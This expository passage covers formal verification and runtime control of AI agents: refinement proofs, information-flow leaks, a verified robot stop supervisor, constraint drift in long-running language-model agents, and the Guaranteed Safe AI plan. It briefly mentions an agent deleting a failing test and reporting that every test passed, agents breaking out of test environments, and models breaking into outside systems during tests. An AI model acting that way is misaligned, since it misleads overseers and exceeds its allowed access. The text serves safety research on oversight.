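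Those figures are out of date. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems each and allowed up to two attempts to correct each file. The table shows the share of final files that matched the intended problem.

| Model | No worked example | One worked example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
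| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

Most of the gain came from the models, not the corrections, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were right at least 93% of the time on the first attempt. Balyo and Chrpa (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, found similar accuracy with informal goals written by video game testers. All six models they tested were right more than 92% of the time, and the best reached 96%.

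Results are less clear for PDDL 2.1, an extension that covers time and quantities. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 wrote files that passed all the automatic checks in 93% to 100% of cases, but only 6.7% to 25% matched the reference file exactly apart from the names of objects. Many of the others may be correct, since different files can describe the same task, but Rosa and colleagues had no test of equivalence for these problems. One of their automatic checks used a language model to compare each file with the description. They reviewed 24 of its judgments from the GPT-4.1-mini runs by hand and agreed with only 13.

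Planetarium also tests a narrower skill than translating safety rules. As *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out, it covers three classical planning domains and supplies the action descriptions. A score of 100% shows that a model can write down a starting state and a goal, but not that it can list everything an action might destroy, which Weld and Etzioni's planner requires.

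## From a verified model to a running system

A correct formula for the backup rule describes a model, but the owner of the disk cares about the running system, in which real programs write to a real tape. Engineers can derive the program from the model and prove at each stage that the rule still holds, or they can leave the program unverified and run it under a verified supervisor. In both cases the proof covers only what the model represents.

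### Adding detail step by step

In correctness by construction, the designer starts with a model simple enough that they can prove the property, then adds detail in small steps until the result is a program. Each step must be a refinement, meaning that every trace of the more detailed system, ignoring the added details, is also a trace of the earlier model.

The first model of the disk agent might contain only two sets, the files on the disk and the files on tape. The action delete(f) is available only if f is on tape, so no trace of this model deletes a file that has no backup.

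The second model adds the backup log. The agent cannot inspect the tape, so delete(f) now requires a log entry for f. To prove that this is a refinement, the designer needs an invariant that links the two models, namely that every file in the log is on tape. Given this invariant, the first model allows every deletion that the second allows. To preserve the invariant, the system has to write the copy before the log entry. If it wrote the entry first and the tape then jammed, the log would list a file that has no copy.

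The third model splits the deletion into two steps, reading the log and removing the file. The proof fails because another program could erase the tape between them. Zheng and colleagues found the same gap by testing checks on a real database. With the model, the designer finds it before anyone writes the code, and can add a lock that keeps the tape unchanged until the deletion finishes.

Let T₁ be the traces of the model and T₂ those of the refined system. Refinement means T₂ ⊆ T₁. If the model has a property P, then T₁ ⊆ P, so T₂ ⊆ P. Safety properties therefore still hold after any number of refinements. The same argument covers liveness properties if the traces are complete runs. But some methods compare only the finite beginnings of runs, so they count a program that does nothing as a refinement of every model. A proof by such a method can show that file B is protected, but not that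 disk usage ever falls below 90%.

Engineers have extended this kind of proof to the compiled code of seL4, a small operating system kernel of about ten thousand lines. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine. According to *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, its developers needed hundreds of thousands of lines of proof, mostly written by hand and all checked by computer, to show that the C code behaves as the specification requires. An automatic tool then translates the C code and the compiled program into a common language and proves them equivalent, one short stretch at a time, so the guarantee does not depend on the compiler being correct.

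The chain of proofs stops at the processor, which the developers have to assume works as its manual describes. It also applies only to particular versions of the kernel, so a seemingly trivial change to the code can invalidate it.

### A refinement that leaks

The argument from T₂ ⊆ T₁ works because a system satisfies a safety property whenever each of its traces does. An information-flow property depends on how traces relate to one another, so removing some traces can make it fail.

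Suppose the model lets the agent delete A and C in either order, regardless of the medical test result stored on the same disk. The programmer has to choose an order and writes code that makes the order depend on the test result.

| Test result | Order in the model | Order in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | A then C, or C then A | A then C |
| Negative | A then C, or C then A | C then A |

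In the model, an outsider who sees "A then C" in the deletion log learns nothing about the result, because a negative result could have come with the same order. Both runs of the program are traces of the model, so the program is a correct refinement and satisfies the backup rule. But the two runs now produce different logs, so the outsider can infer the result. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. The result was hidden only because the model left the order open, and refinement settles such choices.

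A designer can avoid the paradox by requiring a stronger property, observational determinism, from the start. It holds when any two traces that start alike for the outsider continue to look alike. If every pair of traces in T₁ meets this condition, so does every pair in the smaller set T₂, so refinement preserves the property. The model in the table fails immediately, so the designer must choose a fixed order before going further. However, the property also rules out harmless variation, such as an agent that picks the order by tossing a coin.

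Information can also leak through details the model leaves out, such as timing. The specification of a processor's instructions defines what each one does but not how long it takes. Another program can measure the delays and infer secrets from them. The Spectre attacks, which exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time, need a timing channel of this kind to get the stolen data out. seL4's developers tried to close such channels in the kernel but found that existing hardware lacked the mechanisms they needed. They then worked with the designers of an open-source processor at ETH Zurich on a small change to the instruction specification.

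### Joining components that keep secrets

Two monitors on one program are easy to combine, since a step goes ahead only if both allow it. Confidentiality guarantees are harder to combine. In the late 1980s, the computer scientist Daryl McCullough described two components that each protect confidential information on their own but leak it when connected.

In the disk version of his example, a disk agent and a tape agent each send and receive secret messages. The disk agent publicly announces when the count is over, and each agent then publishes whether the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Before the announcement, either agent may send any number of messages. An outsider therefore learns nothing from either agent's result alone about the messages that agent received, because it could have sent one more or one fewer.

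Suppose the agents send messages only to each other, and the owner sends messages only to the disk agent. A message between the agents adds one to both counts, while a message from the owner adds one only to the disk agent's count.

| Messages between the agents | Messages from the owner | Disk agent publishes | Tape agent publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Odd | Odd |
| 3 | 1 | Even | Odd |

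If the two answers differ, the outsider knows that the owner has sent something.

Each agent alone satisfies generalized noninterference, which requires every public behaviour to be compatible with every possible secret input. Each does this by adjusting how many messages it sends. Once the agents are connected, any adjustment changes both counts, so it no longer hides anything. McCullough proposed a stronger property, restrictiveness, which requires a component to be able to hide a change in its secret inputs through what it does afterwards, even if a public input comes next. The tape agent is not restrictive, because after the announcement it is too late to send another message. Connecting restrictive components always produces a restrictive system.

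In 1994, John McLean developed a general theory of properties like these. They usually still hold when components run side by side or pass data in one direction. They often fail when a component's output returns to it through another component, as in the loop between the disk agent and the tape agent. They also often fail under refinement.

### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract specifies what a component guarantees as long as the rest of the system meets certain assumptions. The disk agent's contract could include the assumption that no other component publishes a count of the same messages. A designer who connects the tape agent can then see that it breaks this assumption and remove one of the two counts. The contract does not itself preserve confidentiality when the agents are connected, but it lists the assumptions the designer needs to check.

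Contracts do more for safety properties, where components can even rely on each other. Suppose the disk agent keeps an index of the files on disk, the tape agent keeps the backup log, and each deletes a copy only if the other's record lists one. The reasoning looks circular, because each agent's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the other's record. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport worked out when such circles are harmless. It is enough that each guarantee lasts one step longer than the assumption behind it:

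- If the log has been accurate up to step n, the disk agent keeps its guarantee up to step n + 1.
- If the index has been accurate up to step n, the tape agent keeps its guarantee up to step n + 1.

Both records are accurate at the start, so by induction both guarantees hold at every step. The argument assumes that the agents never delete at the same step, which the shared permit ensures.

The same circular argument cannot prove liveness properties. If each agent promises to back up a file once the other has done so, both can wait forever without breaking their contracts. Leveson also argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so someone still has to prove that the separate contracts together guarantee the intended constraint.

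### A verified supervisor for an unverified robot

Some components are too complicated to build by refinement. Navigation software, for example, estimates a robot's position from noisy sensors and may contain neural networks. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) leaves that software unverified and adds a small supervisor that can stop the robot. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is widely used software for connecting the parts of a robot.

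Their four-wheeled robot inspects a store of nuclear waste and must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The supervisor is a belief-desire-intention agent with a single plan. When a laser reading produces the belief "too close", the agent sends a stop signal and records the belief "stopped". Another small program normally passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels, but after a stop signal it replaces them with a speed of zero.

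The team used a model checker on the supervisor and used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to model the program in the middle. Both verifications succeeded, but the verified properties are weaker than the requirement.

| Requirement | Proved property |
|---|---|
| The robot stops | The supervisor believes that the robot has stopped |
| It stops immediately | The supervisor has this belief eventually |
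| The stop signal overrides the navigation software | It does so in the Dafny model, while the robot runs a Python program |

The supervisor itself adds the belief right after sending the signal, so the first property would hold even if the wheels kept turning. The second gap exists because the model checker cannot handle deadlines. Delays matter at this distance because a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second. In the Dafny model, the program sends a zero speed only when the next speed command arrives, so the proof does not cover what happens if the navigation software crashes and sends no more commands.

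Tests covered part of what the proofs left out. In a laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and it stopped every time. In simulation, the supervisor had to intervene often, even after the team adjusted the navigation software to avoid unsafe routes. The supervisor and the navigation software share a laser scanner and a computer, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues want to separate the two systems in a final version. They also note that stopping may leave the robot next to a hazard, and they defer guarantees about the whole system to future work.

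The design still has an advantage over a proof or a check alone, because the constraint is precise and separate from the robot's task, the component that enforces it is small enough to examine exhaustively, and that examination stays valid when somebody replaces the navigation software. It suits places like a nuclear store, where people can list the hazards in advance.

### Constraints that a long run can lose

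Language-model agents have a further gap between the formal model and the running system. The usual formal model gives the agent's policy the whole history of the run. In practice, software summarises the history when it grows too long, passes parts of the task to other agents and resumes old tasks in new conversations. A rule that the owner states in the first message, such as "never delete a file that has no backup", may therefore no longer affect the hundredth action.

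Prohibitions seem especially fragile. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) gave models eight rules for a software-debugging task, three that required something and five that forbade something. After the researchers added about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions, the models kept meeting the requirements but broke the prohibitions more often. An overseer who checked only for the required outputs would have missed these violations. Rules can also be lost when an agent resumes an old task. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) addresses cases where the safety constraints have become separated from the description of the resumed task. It proposes a software layer that stores earlier constraints and returns the relevant ones to the conversation.

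The length of the history is not the only cause. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), the danger came from leaving out the constraints, not from shortening the history itself. Keeping the text of the constraints may not be enough. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes agents that act on an old version of a fact or rule even when they have the current one available. On 50 test questions, keeping an explicit record of the current state helped, but letting a model reason at length did not (its score went from 84% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance).

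Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call the problem constraint drift and propose to take the rules out of the conversation altogether. Software outside the agents stores each rule as a signed record, which contains a test that a program can run, the rule's scope, its priority, its expiry date and its version number. Before a critical action, such as deleting a file or sending data outside the organisation, the software checks several things:

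- The agent is working from the current version of the rules.
- The authority it received from the owner or another agent covers the action.
- Any sensitive data involved may go where the action would send it.
- The action passes the test in every active rule, and the agent has supplied the evidence those rules require.

The software then allows or blocks the action and records the decision. If the owner adds a rule at noon and a helper agent is still working from the morning's version, the first check blocks the helper's next deletion. Li and colleagues also suggest training agents by comparing only runs that followed the rules, so that an agent that deletes a failing test cannot win the comparison by reporting that all tests passed.

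They tried a reduced version on AgentLeak, a set of 4,979 recorded runs in which several agents handle private information. The table shows the percentage of runs in which forbidden information appeared in each place.

| Protection | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 68.8 | 46.7 | 68.9 |
| Filter on the final answer | 2.9 | 68.8 | 46.7 | 68.8 |
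| Check on all three | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 5.7 |

The result is good evidence that a filter on the final answer misses most leaks. It is weaker evidence for the full proposal, because the software edited recordings and the agents never had to work with the edited messages. The test also covered only the checks on data and the audit record, not the rules about versions and delegated authority. In a further test on the same recordings, the strictest setting prevented every leak but also removed all the information the agents were allowed to include in their final answers. A more selective setting kept all the permitted information and stayed within a 2% limit on forbidden information in 98.3% of runs.

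A signature proves that nobody has altered a rule since it was approved, but not that the test in the record means the same as the owner's words. Li and colleagues accept that some instructions, such as "be careful with this data", will never become tests and must go to a person instead. When a rule has an exact form, moving it out of the conversation seems clearly better than repeating it to the model. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) applies this approach to a robot arm. A separate tool stores the obstacle's position and checks the route before the arm moves, however long the conversation has become.

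### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out an ambitious plan for getting from a model to a running system. The plan, called Guaranteed Safe AI, is meant as a common framework for several research projects and has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

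For the disk agent, the world model might include the chance that a tape becomes unreadable, and the specification might limit the chance of losing a needed file to one in a million per year. The verifier would have to show that each plan stays within this limit before it is carried out. Since the guarantee comes from this check, the agent can be a neural network that nobody understands.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Their scale for specifications has eight levels, which the disk can illustrate.

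| Level | Specification | Example on the disk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent has only its task |
| 1 | People judge the system by intuition | Reviewers read some runs and say whether they look safe |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | "Delete nothing valuable", as a language model understands it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | No deletion without a backup |
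| 4 | Logic that uses neural networks for some human concepts | No deletion of files that a trained network classes as precious |
| 5 | AI-written parts that people have audited | An AI drafts a rule for each kind of file and people check them all |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Experts define every kind of data loss |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | No longer a specification for a disk |

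The language-model verifier that Sah and colleagues tested used a level 2 specification, and most of the rules designers can enforce today are at level 3. Higher-level specifications cover more kinds of harm but are much harder to write. More capable systems also need more accurate specifications. A measure that normally correlates with harm can stop doing so once a system searches for ways around it, as when the disk agent overwrites B instead of deleting it.

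The scale for world models starts with having no model, then moves through simulators that nobody can inspect to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The top level needs no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The scale for verifiers runs from no guarantee at level 0 to a proof short enough for people to read at level 10. Ordinary testing is at levels 1 and 2. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not covered.

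### What critics say about the world model

Großmann's condition, that the world model has to be right, is manageable for a disk. But Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a system that screens requests for synthetic DNA and rejects sequences that could harm people. Such a system would need a model of how molecules affect the human body. They acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells.

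Andrew Dickson raised objections of this kind in an essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Nora Ammann, who helped write the original paper, wrote a reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She names Dickson's essay and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, as the two most substantive critiques.

People are even harder to model than cells. One commenter on Ammann's post asked how anybody could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a model that includes everything a person might do. The paper proposes describing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. That can work for a self-driving car, which can allow for a pedestrian stepping out in any direction at any plausible speed, but it works badly for a system that talks to people. If the model lets a listener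 react to any sentence in any way, no sentence can be proved harmless, so the system can't say anything. To permit anything useful, the model has to rule out some reactions, and the guarantee then depends on an unproved claim about psychology.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer three broader replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps still holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is right, but the guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. With ε = 0.001 and a thousand steps, the bound is about 37%. Raising it to 99.9% would require an ε of about one in a million, and somebody would have to justify that number.

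Their second reply is less convincing. They argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, accurate models of the world must be possible. But to cause harm, a system needs only one plan that works, and it can correct its course along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that might happen. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot audit.

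Third, they point out that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least states them. This is the best of the three replies. It is a reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down does not make them true. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated but had internet access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists agents breaking out of test environments among the incidents that have damaged trust in AI.

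Some of the criticism misunderstands the proposal. Martinez Suñe replied to the charge that supporters promise a failure rate of 0% by saying that the specification can allow a small probability of harm. The paper recommends monitoring a system while it runs because the world model may be wrong, which answers another commenter on Ammann's post, who argued that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. If observations stop fitting the model, a simpler backup controller can take over and bring the system to a safe state.

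### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which started in 2024 under David Dalrymple. It originally aimed to run AI in areas such as energy and medicine behind a verified gatekeeper, and to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

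The plan has since changed considerably. ARIA (2025) explained in November that it had stopped a planned phase of machine-learning research because many of the abilities the programme needed were likely to arrive soon without its help. ARIA moved the phase's £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore try to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

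Ammann is now the director and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems, but the first-round projects will run to completion. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with targets that range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. According to ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the teams work in eight-week sprints so that they can raise their aims as AI improves. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

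ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, but the new focus also avoids much of the criticism. Software has a precise description, and proving that a program never writes outside its own memory requires no model of psychology or biology. The approach also has a precedent in HACMS, an American defence programme in which systems with verified components, including seL4, withstood teams of professional attackers, even on a manned helicopter. The old obstacle was that proofs became too expensive as systems grew.

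### When proof becomes cheap

That obstacle is shrinking fast. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. In October, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof of that result fills about 15,000 pages.

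Nobody has to trust the agents that write such proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof, regardless of its length or who found it. Of the three parts they describe, the verifier has therefore come much closer to what they hoped for in 2024.

If proofs took little effort, engineers working on a system like the disk agent could repeat the whole proof after every change to the code, whereas seL4's developers have had to protect particular versions from changes. They could verify the delete tool, the backup program and the log together instead of only the most important one. They could also test a specification by having agents search for a run that satisfies it and still loses the owner's data.

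Mathematicians had agreed on the statements of the two theorems long before the agents started work, but safety properties lack that advantage. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, while for the disk, somebody has to decide which files matter, what counts as a readable copy and how often tapes fail. Language models can help write this down, but Zhan and colleagues found that their formulas often do not match the intended rule. A checker does not catch such errors, because it accepts a correct proof of the wrong formula. It also accepts any conclusion if the assumptions contradict each other, for instance if one part of a model has tapes that never jam and another has a tape that has jammed.

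Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and the programme funds some tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions. For the disk, the most useful of these might be a simple check in which a person or program reads the copy back from the tape before the agent deletes A.
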